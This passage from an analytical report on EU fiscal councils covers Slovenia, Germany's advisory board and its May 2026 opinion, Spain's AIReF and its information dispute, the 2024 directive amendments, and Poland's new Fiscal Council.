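Slovenia had independent economic analysis throughout those years because it divides the work between two institutions. The older of the two, the Institute of Macroeconomic Analysis and Development (IMAD), produces economic forecasts, and the Fiscal Council monitors the fiscal rules. Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands have a similar division. According to the European Commission, these states thought it efficient to let an established forecaster keep producing the economic forecast for the budget and to give the monitoring to another body.

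In the earlier example, IMAD would supply the growth forecast of 1% or 2%, and the Fiscal Council would judge whether a plan to spend €510 billion complied with the fiscal rule. Because the council was vacant, no one made that judgment, though IMAD took on some of the council's tasks.

A finding by the EU institutions triggers Slovenia's correction mechanism, so it could have started without a council. But there was no council to publish the three required assessments, including the one on the escape clause. A government that wanted to use the clause would have faced objections from the EU institutions and the opposition, but not from an official national body.

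The Commission also thinks that having two institutions may make it harder for the public to recognise one body as the national budget watchdog. That seems a real disadvantage for a new council whose influence depends on publicity, particularly when the other institution is much better established.

In its first months, the council found that the budget documents for 2018 and 2019 complied only partially with the fiscal rules, and it called for further measures. The government rejected this view and proposed that parliament override the council's concerns. STA thought this showed the council was weak because it could criticise but not act, and that the package vote had already damaged its public standing. This is a journalist's judgement rather than a measured effect, but it fits the argument of Calmfors and Wren-Lewis that such bodies depend on a reputation for impartiality. The bargaining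 needed to meet the two-thirds rule may have undermined the reputation that the rule was supposed to provide.

One exchange suggests that the relationship later became more routine. The Government of Slovenia's *213th correspondence session of the Government of the Republic of Slovenia* (2024) records that the government adopted a formal position on the council's assessment of the 2025–27 budget documents on 19 April 2024. The government acknowledged that it did not yet have all the information it needed for a final medium-term strategy that met both national and EU requirements. It had prepared the documents because the Fiscal Rule Act required them by then, and it promised to develop them into a full strategy by autumn.

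This exchange largely followed the comply-or-explain rule, since the council published an assessment and the government replied with a reason and a date. The reply does not show that the government changed any spending or tax figure as a result.

Slovenia's council has stayed small because the law limits it to fewer than six staff. In March 2022 the Commission started a project to strengthen the council's analysis, which it announced in *Improving Slovenian Fiscal Council's fiscal supervision capacity* (2022). By 2025 the council reported some work on the long-term sustainability of public finances, which most councils of its size do not study. According to the Government of Slovenia's web page *Fiscal Council*, its official remit also includes checking the draft state budget and drawing attention to exceptional circumstances.

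### Germany's Stability Council and its board

Germany had no trouble with appointments. It attached its fiscal council to the Stability Council (Stabilitätsrat), a body in which federal and state finance ministers monitor public budgets. The federal finance minister and one state counterpart co-chair it. Twice a year, it checks whether German public finances as a whole comply with the EU's fiscal rules.

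The ministers on the Stability Council are thus judging the combined result of their own budgets. Its Independent Advisory Board (Unabhängiger Beirat) provides the outside check by publishing an opinion before each council decision. Under EU law, Germany's fiscal council is this board, not the Stability Council.

The board has nine members, most with renewable five-year terms. Several institutions send people to it:

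- The Bundesbank (the central bank) and the German Council of Economic Experts have one member each.
- The research institutes that produce the Joint Economic Forecast send one. The institutes take turns to host the project, and the current host supplies the member.
- The associations of municipalities and of social security funds name one each.
- The federal government and the states name two each.

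The members in May 2026 reflected this mixture. They included an economist from the Bundesbank, an official of the federal pension insurance fund, a representative of the association of German cities and a former state premier. Thiess Büttner, a professor at Erlangen-Nuremberg, was the chair.

The institutes behind the Joint Economic Forecast, rather than the board, examine the federal government's economic projection and decide whether to endorse it. They also evaluate past forecasts, and a statute forbids them to take instructions. The board compares the government's projection with those of the Bundesbank, the IMF and others, then assesses the finance ministry's forecast of revenue, spending and the deficit. It does not formally endorse the ministry's forecast, produce its own, estimate the cost of policies or make long-term projections.

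### Less than one full-time post

The board reported a technical staff of 0.9 full-time posts (0.75 for an economist and 0.15 for an administrator) in the European Commission's December 2025 fact sheet. The median EU council has 6.5 people.

The figure is so low partly because of how Germany divides the work. The Commission's count excludes the staff of the Joint Economic Forecast, who handle endorsement. The Stability Council helps with the website, secretariat and accounts, and several board members are backed by institutions that employ their own economists. The 0.9 posts therefore cover only the board's own staff, and considerably more staff time goes into its opinions.

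Even so, the board reported that it needed more resources. In 2024 it spent €170,000 on a budget of €150,000 and covered the gap by delaying invoices.

The board's legal protections are weaker than its clean verdict in 2017 might suggest. The Stability Council's duty to follow the board's assessment or explain itself, and the board's right to ask for information, appear only in the Stability Council's own rules of procedure. No provision expressly forbids board members to take instructions, although the rules stress their independence. The Commission's 2017 report listed Germany among the states whose national provisions contained comply or explain, which is correct if rules of procedure count. But it is odd to put this safeguard in rules that belong to the body the board is supposed to check.

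The board's lack of a statutory right to information has hampered its work. In 2017 the Commission noted that German law gave the board's host access to information, and assumed that the board would benefit. In autumn 2024, however, the board received no fiscal projection. The Stabilitätsrat (2025) recorded the board's complaint of June 2025 that the Stabilitätsrat had several times in recent years provided no projection or an incomplete one, which had prevented a well-founded check.

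The board also reported no official reaction from the government in 2024, only informal emails that it could not make public. The Stability Council did not respond to the board's comments on the design of Germany's fiscal rules, because it considered the subject outside the board's mandate.

By October 2025 the board again had a projection to examine. In its *Stellungnahme des unabhängigen Beirats* (2025), it thought the finance ministry's forecast too pessimistic at first and too optimistic later. The ministry had assumed that money for defence and from a new infrastructure fund would be spent faster than seemed likely. Its figures for later years stayed within the EU limit only because they included substantial savings that the governments still had to find.

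### The opinion of May 2026

The board's most detailed recent opinion, *25. Stellungnahme zur Sitzung des Stabilitätsrats am 11. Mai 2026* (2026), is 23 pages long. The board received the projection on 17 April and finished the opinion by 4 May.

The opinion concerns the net expenditure path, a yearly ceiling on the growth of government spending that has been the EU's main fiscal target since 2024. The ceiling excludes interest payments, EU-funded spending, unemployment costs due to the business cycle, and one-off measures. It also adjusts for tax changes, so a government can spend more if it raises taxes to pay for it. Germany set its own ceilings in a multi-year plan, which the EU's finance ministers approved in October 2025.

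| Germany, general government | 2025 | 2026 (ministry forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on net expenditure growth | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Net expenditure growth | 3.9% | about 5¾% |
| Deficit, % of GDP | 2.7 | 4¼ |
| Deficit after the defence exemption, % of GDP | 2.3 | 3½ |
| Debt, % of GDP | 63.5 | 66½ |

Spending growth in 2026 is about 1¼ percentage points above the ceiling, and higher defence spending explains only about half of the excess. Yet the board agreed with the Stability Council that Germany was not breaking the expenditure rule, for two reasons. The EU records deviations in a control account, so the underspending in 2025 offsets part of the overspending in 2026. An escape clause also lets Germany exclude the increase in defence spending since 2021. The clause leaves Germany with a credit at the end of 2026, when the account would otherwise show an excess of about ¼% of GDP.

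The board objected mainly to the ceilings themselves. The Commission's reference path, on the slower seven-year schedule, would have allowed spending to grow by 1.6% in 2026, while Germany's plan allowed 4.5%. The plan reached this higher figure by making favourable assumptions about growth and inflation and leaving more of the consolidation to later years. The board pointed out that Germany could satisfy the expenditure rule in 2026 while running a deficit above 3% of GDP, even after the defence exemption.

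The board did not think the deficit had to be that high. Defence and investment spending had repeatedly fallen short of plans, and outside deficit forecasts were all lower than the ministry's: 3.7% of GDP from the Joint Economic Forecast, 3.8% from the IMF and about 4% from the Bundesbank. The ministry's caution is the reverse of the optimism that Jonung and Larch found in German growth forecasts. The board thought careful budgeting could bring the adjusted deficit close to or below 3% without a drastic consolidation.

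The board directly asked the Stability Council to update the draft decision, which still relied on a January growth forecast of 1.0% although the government had lowered its forecast to 0.5% in April. By a simple calculation, the revision alone would add 0.2% of GDP to the deficit. The board also asked for more precise published figures, because the Stability Council rounded its projections to quarter-points and outsiders could not reproduce the calculations. Even the board could not verify the exempt defence spending in detail. The Stability Council puts the credit at the end of 2026 at ¼% of GDP, while the board puts it at about ½%.

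It also wrote that it was surprised ("verwundert") that the Stability Council was worried about the 3% limit but had not warned those responsible for the budgets or proposed a way to stay below the limit.

### What the ministers did with it

The Stability Council met on 11 May and adopted a decision that left the ministry's figures unchanged (Stabilitätsrat, 2026). The council acknowledged that the war in the Middle East would slow growth, but the projection was still based on the January forecast. The ministers noted "with concern" that the deficit could exceed 3% of GDP and promised to watch it. They repeated their call from the previous autumn for decisive reforms but gave no specific warning.

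Their press release summarised the board's opinion in one paragraph, reporting that the board found the spending projection broadly plausible, agreed that Germany was complying, thought the 3% limit achievable with adjustments where necessary, and urged ministers to limit the rise in debt. It left out the board's surprise at the missing warning. Neither the press release nor the decision explains why the Stability Council gave no warning, although the comply-or-explain rule seems to require an explanation.

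The federal finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, came closest to answering when he defended the higher debt as necessary and argued that failing to invest would cost far more in the long run. His co-chair, Björn Fecker of Bremen, was closer to the board's position. He wanted an eventual limit on the defence exemption in Germany's national rules, an exemption the board had recommended phasing out.

The federal government sent the Bundestag the decision on 21 May, along with the board's full opinion, so the board's criticism did reach parliament. On 3 June the Commission published its *Bericht gemäß Artikel 126 Absatz 3 des Vertrags* (2026) on five states, including Germany and Slovenia. Such a report is the first step of the EU's excessive deficit procedure and does not by itself establish a breach.

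### Did Germany comply only in form?

That reading is easy to support. Germany, as a euro-area member, had to create an independent monitor, but gave it less than one staff post and no statutory right to information. The ministers it monitors sometimes sent it no figures and, at least in 2024, did not answer it publicly.

Germany's best reply is that other bodies already did the analysis. The Council of Economic Experts was decades old, the Bundesbank publishes regular studies of public finances, and several institutes produce the Joint Economic Forecast, so hiring ten more economists to repeat their work would waste money. The 2026 opinion gives this argument some support. The board used a Bundesbank article to explain why Germany's ceilings were so high, and its criticism that most of the new debt was filling gaps in the budget drew on work by the Bundesbank, the Council of Economic Experts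 and the ifo institute. With so few staff, the board could hardly have produced all of that itself.

The reply is convincing on the growth forecast. An independent group endorses the forecast under clear statutory protection, and a second team inside the board would add little.

It is weaker for the fiscal rules. In autumn 2025 the board assessed Germany's performance against the EU's main fiscal target without another forecast of net expenditure to compare with the ministry's. The Joint Economic Forecast first included one in spring 2026, when it was the only published forecast available for that comparison. More staff might have helped, since a council with five or six economists could have prepared a rough projection of its own, including in autumn 2024, when the ministers sent none.

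Other advisers also cannot replace the board in its dealings with the government. The Stability Council has a duty to answer the board, even if only under its own rules of procedure, but no duty to answer the Bundesbank, which is free to criticise the budget. Germany already had plenty of economists, so this duty was the main thing a new council could add. It has worked poorly, and more staff would not fix it. A statutory right to information and a published reply to each opinion would cost almost nothing and would probably do more for the board than several extra posts.

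The description "only in form" is therefore too harsh for the growth forecast but close to right for the duty to respond. The distinction made little legal difference because, without an EU definition of adequate resources, a council with very little capacity of its own was enough. The board will receive €210,000 in 2026 and €180,000 a year from 2027, which is a permanent increase of €30,000 over its 2024 budget.

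## Spain: a large new council and its dispute over information

Spain's council, the Independent Authority for Fiscal Responsibility (AIReF), is far larger than Germany's board. According to the European Commission's December 2025 report, AIReF had 67 staff in 2024, about ten times the EU median, and a budget of about €11 million, compared with a median of around €900,000. Only some older institutions that also do other work report more staff. AIReF had no predecessor whose reputation it could inherit, and it spent much of its first four years arguing with the finance ministry about what information it could see.

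### Where AIReF came from

Parliament created AIReF by an organic law, which ranks above ordinary budget laws (BOE, *Ley Orgánica 6/2013, de 14 de noviembre*, 2013). Its preamble presents the council as a way to comply with the 2011 directive. The statute that the government adopted in March 2014 also gives the 2012 treaty and Regulation 473/2013 as reasons for the law (BOE, 2014). The dates fit this account. The government sent its bill to parliament on 28 June 2013, about a month after the EU adopted the regulation, and the law followed two weeks after the regulation's deadline.

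Spain was also under pressure as a borrower because in 2012 it had accepted conditional euro-area assistance for its banks. The law's preamble does not mention that assistance. The Ministerio de Hacienda's June 2013 press release, *Creada la Autoridad Independiente de Responsabilidad Fiscal*, refers to "international" as well as European commitments, which could include the conditions. It also links the council to a domestic review of public administration.

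EU law is enough to explain why Spain set up a council and roughly when, but not why the council is so large, since a small unit inside the audit office could also have met the regulation. The bank assistance may have made a token body harder to defend, but nothing in the law confirms this.

### President, money and remit

A single president runs AIReF, rather than a group of members as in Slovenia and Germany. The finance minister proposes a candidate with at least ten years' experience in analysing public finances. A committee of the Congress, the lower house, questions the candidate and must approve them by an absolute majority. If it has not done so within 15 days, a simple majority in a Senate committee is enough. The cabinet then appoints the candidate for a single six-year term.

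The Senate route is a fallback of the kind that Slovenia lacked, though it only helps a government that can win a vote there.

AIReF's division directors form an executive committee that assists the president. The cabinet appoints them too, but only from names the president puts forward. Most of the staff must be career civil servants, and the rest must come from national or international bodies that do economic or budgetary analysis or control. These rules probably helped AIReF start quickly, because it could recruit people who already knew how Spanish budgets work. They also mean that some staff may have worked for the ministries they now assess.

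AIReF is funded mainly by a fee it collects from the governments it monitors: the state, the regions, the social security system and all but the smallest municipalities. Each pays a percentage of its budgeted non-financial spending. In the earlier example of a country that spends €510 billion, a rate of 0.002% would raise about €10 million. AIReF can also charge for studies and receive money from the state budget.

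The fee partly protects AIReF's funding, because AIReF does not depend entirely on a yearly grant and the law reserves the fee revenue for its work. But parliament can change the rate in each year's budget law, and AIReF sends its draft budget to the finance ministry for inclusion in the state budget.

AIReF's remit covers every level of government. By 15 April it reports on the medium-term plan, by 15 July on whether governments are meeting their targets, and by 15 October on draft budgets. When the central government sets an overall deficit target, AIReF has ten days to report on how to divide it among the regions. Its president can speak but not vote in the council where the ministry and the regions negotiate over finance.

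Some regions saw this as an intrusion. Four days after the law passed, leaders in Navarre's parliament asked its lawyers whether the law was unconstitutional and invaded regional powers (Parlamento de Navarra, *Informe emitido a petición de la Junta de Portavoces*, 2013). Porras Gómez (2017) still gave the constitutional doubts special attention in *La posición de la Autoridad Independiente de Responsabilidad Fiscal*.

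By law, governments that depart from a recommendation in one of AIReF's mandatory reports must give reasons. AIReF also issues opinions on its own initiative, on subjects such as long-term debt, and governments can ignore these without giving reasons. It carries out studies when governments request them.

### The dispute over information

Article 4 of the founding law gave AIReF a broad right to economic and financial information about every public administration. AIReF should normally ask the finance ministry first, to avoid duplicate requests. If the ministry's information is insufficient, incomplete or unclear, AIReF can ask the administration concerned directly.

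An administration that fails to cooperate faces a public warning on AIReF's website. Serious or repeated failures can lead to measures under Spain's budget-stability law. AIReF's president decides whether a failure is serious enough to report to the government and parliament. These measures are a much more credible threat to a region than to the finance ministry, which is part of the government that would have to impose them.

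The same article required the finance minister to specify, after consulting AIReF, which data the ministry would keep permanently available. The ministry therefore wrote the detailed rules on what AIReF, which monitored it, could see.

Those rules were narrower than the law. The 2014 statute prevented AIReF from requesting "auxiliary or support" information. A ministerial order of June 2015, BOE's *Orden HAP/1287/2015, de 23 de junio* (2015), similarly excluded notes, drafts, opinions, summaries and internal reports. It also made the finance ministry's central data office the preferred channel. AIReF could turn to another ministry or a region only after that channel had failed, and then had to tell the finance ministry what it had obtained.

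In the earlier example, AIReF would have seen the ministry's €510 billion revenue forecast, but not necessarily the internal note explaining how officials derived it from 2% growth. A council needs that note to judge whether the forecast is reasonable or just convenient.

The ministry had reasonable grounds for some of this. Officials need to be able to write frank drafts without seeing them quoted in a public report, and regions and municipalities were already sending the ministry much of the same data under a 2012 order. But the exclusion covered almost any internal document, and the only such limit in the founding law was respect for confidential information.

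AIReF filed a complaint against the ministry in November 2015 with the Audiencia Nacional, a national court in Madrid, according to Ara's *Spain's Fiscal Authority lodges complaint against Montoro for concealing information about deficit* (2015), which relied on the newspaper El Mundo. AIReF accused the ministry, under Cristóbal Montoro, of exceeding its authority and infringing AIReF's independence. One example was access to data on regional and local governments. The complaint was unusual because AIReF was barely two years old and is administratively attached to the ministry.

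The rules changed after the Commission intervened. On 22 February 2017 the European Commission reported that the council's founding law gave it an appropriate right to information, but that later implementing rules had "unduly" reduced it. Spain's verdict was conditional because of this breach of principle 7.

Montoro signed a partial repeal on 14 March, 20 days later. *Orde HFP/232/2017, do 14 de marzo* (BOE, 2017) removed three articles of the 2015 order, including those on the central data office and on additional requests. It quoted the Commission's concern that parts of the 2015 order could restrict AIReF's access to information, but maintained that the order had been lawful and intended to do the opposite. The ministry promised to draft new rules with AIReF's advice.

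The repeal left the exclusion of notes and drafts in place, but a year later the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Real Decreto 105/2018, de 9 de marzo* (2018) deleted the limit on auxiliary information from AIReF's statute. It also required the central data office to give AIReF all the information it held, and set a normal deadline of five to 15 days for answering requests. The exclusion still appears in the BOE's consolidated copy of the 2015 order, but a royal decree outranks a ministerial order, so the decree should prevail.

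The decree also strengthened the comply-or-explain principle. The 2013 law had required a government to explain in the official file why it had ignored AIReF's recommendations, but did not require anyone to publish the explanation. From April 2018 the reasons had to be public, and AIReF had to publish its own record of whether governments followed its recommendations. Spain had promised the Commission that it would apply the principle properly, and the decree turned that promise, of a kind the ECB had criticised, into a legal duty.

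The 2017 order cites the Commission's report and the 2018 decree cites the treaty, but neither cites a court judgment, so European pressure looks like the more important cause. The lawsuit may still have helped bring the problem to the Commission's attention. Practical problems may have outlasted the legal ones. In May 2018, after the decree had taken effect, a parliamentary committee asked AIReF and the ministry to work on a memorandum about access to information, according to BOE's *Resolución de 9 de mayo de 2018* (2018).

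The Commission's influence is clearer in Spain than in Slovenia. The minister who had made the rules could repeal them on his own, and he gave his reasons in the repeal order.

### How the ministry answered recommendations

AIReF was asking for explanations before the 2018 decree. In 2015 it adopted a resolution setting out what kinds of recommendation it makes and how it would follow them up, as it recalled in a letter (AIReF, 2016). It also wrote to the ministry to ask what had happened to its advice on the 2016 state budget, and the ministry replied in writing (Ministerio de Hacienda, *Respuesta a la carta de la AIReF*).

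In a similar exchange over the 2015 fiscal targets, AIReF proposed that the ministry set out a method for calculating the spending rule, which limits how fast a government's expenditure can grow, so that each administration could work out its own limit in advance. Suppose a region spent €10 billion last year and the rule allows growth of 2%. Its limit is €10.2 billion if all its spending counts. If €1 billion of last year's spending is exempt, the limit on the rest is €9.18 billion. The region cannot use the rule to guide its spending if it learns only after the year has ended which items count.

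The Ministerio de Hacienda replied that the state comptroller's office had already published a method for local governments and that the ministry's reporting systems took it into account. It responded to another proposal by saying that the government would decide when the time was right and that the subject went beyond the report in question.

The reply on local governments is a proper explanation that AIReF or anyone else could check. The reply on timing formally meets the comply-or-explain requirement but contains little reasoning for AIReF to challenge. It was still more than Germany's advisory board received in 2024.

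### Is AIReF independent?

The oldest objection is that a finance minister could use the ministry's powers over AIReF to punish it for unwelcome findings. The founding law attaches AIReF to the ministry "for purely organisational and budgetary purposes". The ministry also proposes AIReF's president, and the finance minister prepares the case if the government wants to remove a president for serious breach of duty.

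AIReF's defenders can point out that it has its own legal personality and assets, that its staff may not seek or accept instructions, and that its president can be removed only on grounds listed in the law. The lawsuit is better evidence of independence than these provisions, because it shows that being attached to the ministry did not stop AIReF from objecting publicly. The ministry harmed AIReF in 2015 by controlling information, and it would have had that control whatever AIReF's formal place in the administration.

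AIReF's first president, José Luis Escrivá, left in 2020 to become a minister and is now governor of the Bank of Spain. A president who hopes for a government post has a reason to be lenient with the government. The ban on a second term removes the incentive to please the government for reappointment, but not for other jobs. For two years after leaving, former presidents may not do professional work related to AIReF's evaluation role, but this did not stop Escrivá from joining the cabinet.

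Escrivá's move into government is somewhat less troubling because his six-year term was almost over and he had been president when AIReF took the finance ministry to court. However, that ministry belonged to a conservative government, and he joined one led by the Socialists, so the lawsuit is weak evidence of how he treated the government that later appointed him. Nothing here shows that he softened any report, but readers of AIReF's reports now have a reason to wonder whether he did. A longer ban that expressly covered political office would have removed that reason.

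The 2026 appointment went in the opposite direction, from the ministry to AIReF. Cristina Herrero, Escrivá's successor, had publicly asked for the next president to come from inside AIReF. On 3 March, the day her term ended, the finance ministry instead proposed Inés Olóndriz, its secretary general for regional and local financing (El Español's *Montero opta por un cargo político para presidir la AIReF* (2026)).

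The committee approved her on 25 March by 19 votes to 17, as El Periódico's *El Congreso avala la candidatura de Inés Olóndriz para presidir la AIReF* (2026) reported. Her 19 votes were exactly the absolute majority she needed. The conservative PP and the far-right Vox voted against her, and the Catalan party Junts walked out before the vote. Herrero had won the committee's unanimous support.

No party questioned Olóndriz's competence. The PP's spokesman, Pedro Puy, objected that she would go overnight from being supervised to supervising, and would partly be supervising herself, according to Europa Press's *El Congreso respalda a la candidata de Hacienda como nueva presidenta* (2026). The Socialists replied that Herrero, whom they now called a good president, had also been a senior official in the ministry's regional-financing department. Olóndriz said that she had never belonged to a party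 and that her job had been to give technical advice to her superiors. She had also worked for the city of Barcelona and the rating agency S&P.

The comparison with Herrero is a fair answer to the claim that a ministry official cannot become an independent president, but a weaker one to the narrower complaint about timing. Olóndriz was still in her ministry post when the cabinet appointed her on 31 March (Europa Press' *El Gobierno aprueba en Consejo de Ministros el nombramiento de Inés Olóndriz* (2026)). AIReF's work on regional finances covers policies that she had just been running, so her early reports on the regions will be the obvious test of her independence.

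Herrero had asked to give a final account to the finance committee, but the Socialists did not arrange it. When she appeared before another committee, they criticised her for being indiscreet. The spokesman for Sumar, a left-wing party that voted for Olóndriz, said the ministry's stubbornness had prevented a unanimous vote for her.

Because Spain's threshold for appointment is lower than Slovenia's two-thirds, the government could fill the vacancy in four weeks, with an acting president in between, but it could also install one of its own officials over the objections of the main opposition party. Slovenia's rule would have prevented that, at the risk of leaving the post empty for a year or more.

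### How a new council gained standing

The dispute over Olóndriz is some evidence that AIReF has political standing, since parties do not usually fight over who runs a body that everyone ignores. Even the government's allies complained about how it had treated the outgoing president. However, the dispute is not evidence that AIReF has changed budgets.

AIReF's legal right to information was probably its most important feature. AIReF could go to court in 2015 because parliament had granted it this right and the ministry's order appeared to restrict it. The Commission could also compare the order with the law. Germany's board has no such statutory right, so it had much less to invoke.

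Staff size mattered too, since a council with one economist could not report on every region's budget each autumn. But Ireland and Portugal had early success with smaller councils, and AIReF's staff of 67 partly reflects its job of covering several levels of government. The fixed calendar also helped, because AIReF did not need an invitation to comment and ministers could not easily delay its reports. Having a single president probably made it easier for the press to know whom to quote, though it ties the institution's reputation closely to one person, as the arguments about Escrivá and Olóndriz show.

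The directive, the treaty and the regulation required very little of this design. Spain itself chose the fee, the single president, the staff of dozens and the report on each region's targets. The European rules mattered most for the right to information, where the Commission could hold Spain to a written safeguard and the finance minister could fix the problem himself.

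## The 2024 directive, Poland's new council and Finland's reorganisation

The safeguards that helped Spain's council in its dispute with the finance ministry applied only in the euro area and in the few other states that had opted in to the Fiscal Compact. In April 2024 the EU added similar safeguards to the 2011 directive, which binds all 27 members. *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1265 of 29 April 2024 amending Directive 2011/85/EU* (Council of the EU, 2024) gave members until 31 December 2025 to transpose the changes. Poland created its first fiscal council as a result, and Finland proposed moving the fiscal council's role to another institution.

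### What Article 8a requires

The new Article 8a requires each state to have at least one fiscal council established by national law or another binding provision. The council can still be part of a larger institution, because functional autonomy is enough.

The safeguards on instructions, public communication, appointments, resources and access to information largely repeat those Regulation 473/2013 had already set for the euro area. The directive adds that the state must appoint members through transparent procedures, and that a council must get timely information and have stable as well as adequate resources. It also requires regular evaluations by independent outsiders.

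Each state must give a council five tasks:

- produce, assess or endorse the yearly and multi-year macroeconomic forecasts;
- monitor compliance with national fiscal rules, unless another autonomous body does so;
- carry out the tasks that the EU's new budget regulations give to councils;
- assess whether the national budgetary framework is consistent, coherent and effective;
- take part in regular parliamentary hearings when invited.

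Governments outside the euro area need only a council that assesses forecasts, but euro-area governments still need a forecast that an independent body has produced or endorsed, because Regulation 473/2013 continues to apply.

The comply-or-explain rule covers assessments under the first four tasks. A government must follow them or publicly explain within two months why it has not. This improves on the 2012 principles, which set no deadline, but two months is a long time in a budget calendar. If a council criticises a draft budget on 20 October, the government can wait until 20 December to reply, and parliament may already have voted by then.

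The directive also tightens the check on past forecasts by requiring a body other than the forecaster to carry it out. The state still has to act only after the forecasts have shown significant bias for four consecutive years.

Article 8a sets no minimum staff or budget. The European Court of Auditors found in 2019 that the EU's requirements for fiscal councils were less strict than international standards, and on resources this remains largely true. The directive only provides for the Commission to report on councils' capacity every five years, "with a view to explore minimum standards". A council as small as Germany's might therefore be inadequate under EU law, but the directive gives no figure to judge it against.

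### A role in the multi-year plans, from 2032

Under Regulation 2024/1263, each government sets its net expenditure path in a multi-year plan. The Polish government described the councils' part in this system when it proposed its own council. Its explanatory memorandum, the Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, lists four things that a council can do at the government's request:

- give an opinion on the forecasts and assumptions behind the net expenditure path;
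- assess whether the budget results in the government's yearly progress report comply with that path;
- analyse the reasons for a deviation, without binding the government;
- report, again without binding force, on whether a state in an excessive deficit procedure has done enough (this comes from a separate regulation).

Only the opinion on forecasts and assumptions becomes compulsory, in May 2032, and then only if the council has sufficient capacity.

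That condition suggests that the delay was introduced because some councils lacked capacity. The EU IFI Network, an association of the national councils, had warned during the reform debate that not all of them could provide the assessments the Commission wanted, and that some would need more resources. Eight years gives governments time to build up weak councils. But the condition also gives a government that dislikes scrutiny a reason to keep its council weak, since a council without enough capacity would have no duty to give an opinion. The requirement of adequate resources should prevent this, though it is hard to enforce without a specified minimum.

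The opinion on assumptions is probably the most valuable of the four tasks, because an optimistic assumption raises every later spending ceiling. If the government in the earlier example, which spends €510 billion, assumes growth half a point too high each year, its ceilings also grow half a point too fast. By the fourth year it can spend roughly €10 billion more than a realistic path would allow, or about 1% of GDP, and still comply with the rule. Germany's advisory board objected to the country's ceilings on similar grounds in 2026.

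Other councils have doubts too. Fewer than 40% of the 32 councils surveyed in the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor, Summer 2025* (2025) considered their country's expenditure path plausible. Bulgaria's first plan covers 2025 to 2028, so its government could also set the next ceilings before the duty begins.

Councils can take part earlier if governments let them. Their participation in the first round of plans varied, according to *Examining different models of IFIs*, a presentation by a Commission official (Grevesmühl, 2026). The Dutch government's proposal seems to give councils a narrow role even from 2032. As the Commission describes it, the Dutch councils "can be requested" to give an opinion from May of that year.

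### How much of the Fiscal Compact is now EU law

The Fiscal Compact remains in force, but Grevesmühl says that the new EU framework now reflects its provisions on fiscal councils. This is broadly right for the councils' independence and for the comply-or-explain principle. The change matters most in countries where the government's duty to respond rested on a minister's promise, which is not enough to transpose a directive. The Commission can also go to court itself to enforce a directive, which it cannot do with the treaty.

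The amended directive did not carry over the balanced-budget rule. It requires national fiscal rules that promote both compliance with the EU's deficit and debt limits and a multi-year planning horizon. It has no structural deficit limit of 0.5% of GDP, no automatic correction mechanism and no preference for putting the rules in constitutional law.

Article 8a also omits the three assessments that councils make under the Compact: when to start a correction, whether it is on track and whether an escape clause applies. Euro-area councils still have these tasks under Regulation 473/2013, which the EU intends to amend. A country outside both the euro and the Compact does not have to assign these tasks to its council, although Poland chose to do so in part.

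### Poland's first council

Poland had no fiscal council because its government believed none was required. The memorandum says that until 29 April 2024 only euro-area states had to have one. Poland had also stayed out of the Fiscal Compact, and the original directive required only independent analysis of Poland's fiscal rules, which did not have to come from a separate council.

The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill in November 2024 by 238 votes to 198, with 11 abstentions, TVP Info reported. The government's first draft would have let the finance minister appoint and dismiss the members, though a parliamentary committee had to approve each candidate. Under a Senate amendment, which the Sejm published, the Sejm appoints them with the Senate's consent. The final law, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 20 grudnia 2024 r. o Radzie Fiskalnej* (2025), applies the same procedure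 to dismissals and allows them only on listed grounds.

The council has seven full-time members. The finance minister nominates candidates for the chair, while the president, the head of the Supreme Audit Office, the conference of university rectors, trade unions, employers and local governments each nominate candidates for one of the other six seats. Every nominator must hold an open call and put forward two or three people. A Sejm committee then questions them in public.

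This design avoids some problems seen in other countries. The law requires no special majority for appointments, so a minority cannot hold them up as it did in Slovenia. Members whose terms have ended stay until parliament replaces them. The finance minister also has less control than in Spain, where the ministry proposes the only candidate for president of the fiscal institution.

But the Sejm majority still chooses from each list, and a coalition that controls both chambers could probably pick the seven candidates it likes best. Members serve six years and may serve a second term, which gives those who want one a reason not to offend the majority. The law bars party members and anyone who has held political office or worked as a lobbyist in the previous four years. It does not bar people who left a party within that period, although the Commission's summary of the law suggests that it does.

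On paper, the council has a strong right to information. It can demand data from any public body and set the deadline. If the body fails to deliver, the council can tell the body's supervisor or make the failure public. The council also chooses the outside institution that evaluates it at least every three years.

### Opinions by default, and one near-veto

Most of the Polish council's powers are advisory. It gives opinions on the macroeconomic forecasts, the draft budget and whether the budget complies with national and EU rules. The finance minister must follow the council's assessments or publish an explanation within two months.

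The council normally has 14 days to give an opinion. In special cases the government can extend this to 28 days at the council's request. If the council misses the deadline, its opinion on a forecast or draft budget legally counts as positive. This stops the council from delaying the budget, but in the earlier example, a council still waiting for the ministry's data on day 14 would appear to have accepted the forecast of 2% growth. Letting the budget proceed without an opinion would have prevented delays just as well.

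The council has more power over Poland's own spending rule. In extraordinary circumstances, the government can exceed the limit in the budget law only after the council gives a positive opinion on the effects. The finance minister and the Sejm's budget committee must also agree. This article does not repeat the rule that silence means approval, so it gives the council something close to a veto, which few of the councils described so far have.

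The council has less power over suspending the spending rule in a draft budget. A negative opinion prevents the suspension, but the finance minister does not have to request an opinion, and has reason not to if a negative one is likely.

When the Sejm approved the final text, Michnik's analysis for the think tank FOR, *Polska potrzebuje silnej i niezależnej rady fiskalnej* (2024), criticised the council's limited powers, its weak legal basis and the risk that it would lose its independence. The first criticism is fair for most of the council's tasks, but not for its power to block extra spending. The other two are stronger, because an ordinary law created the council and a later parliament could use another to weaken it, as Hungary's parliament did with its own council.

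### Poland's council since January 2026

Poland filled the posts much faster than Slovenia had. The Sejm's finance committee questioned the candidates on 14 November 2025. It approved both candidates for the chair (Sejm, 2025) and all three of the audit office's candidates. In these cases at least, the committee mainly checked that the candidates were suitable and left the choice to the full chamber.

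On 21 November the Sejm appointed Wojciech Niemyski, one of the audit office's three nominees (Monitor Polski, *Uchwała w sprawie powołania członka Rady Fiskalnej*, 2025). It appointed the nominees of the unions, employers and local governments the same day, in parallel resolutions also published in Monitor Polski. The Senate consented to Sławomir Dudek as chair on 9 December, about three weeks before the council's planned start (Monitor Polski, *Uchwała w sprawie wyrażenia zgody na powołanie Przewodniczącego Rady Fiskalnej*, 2025).

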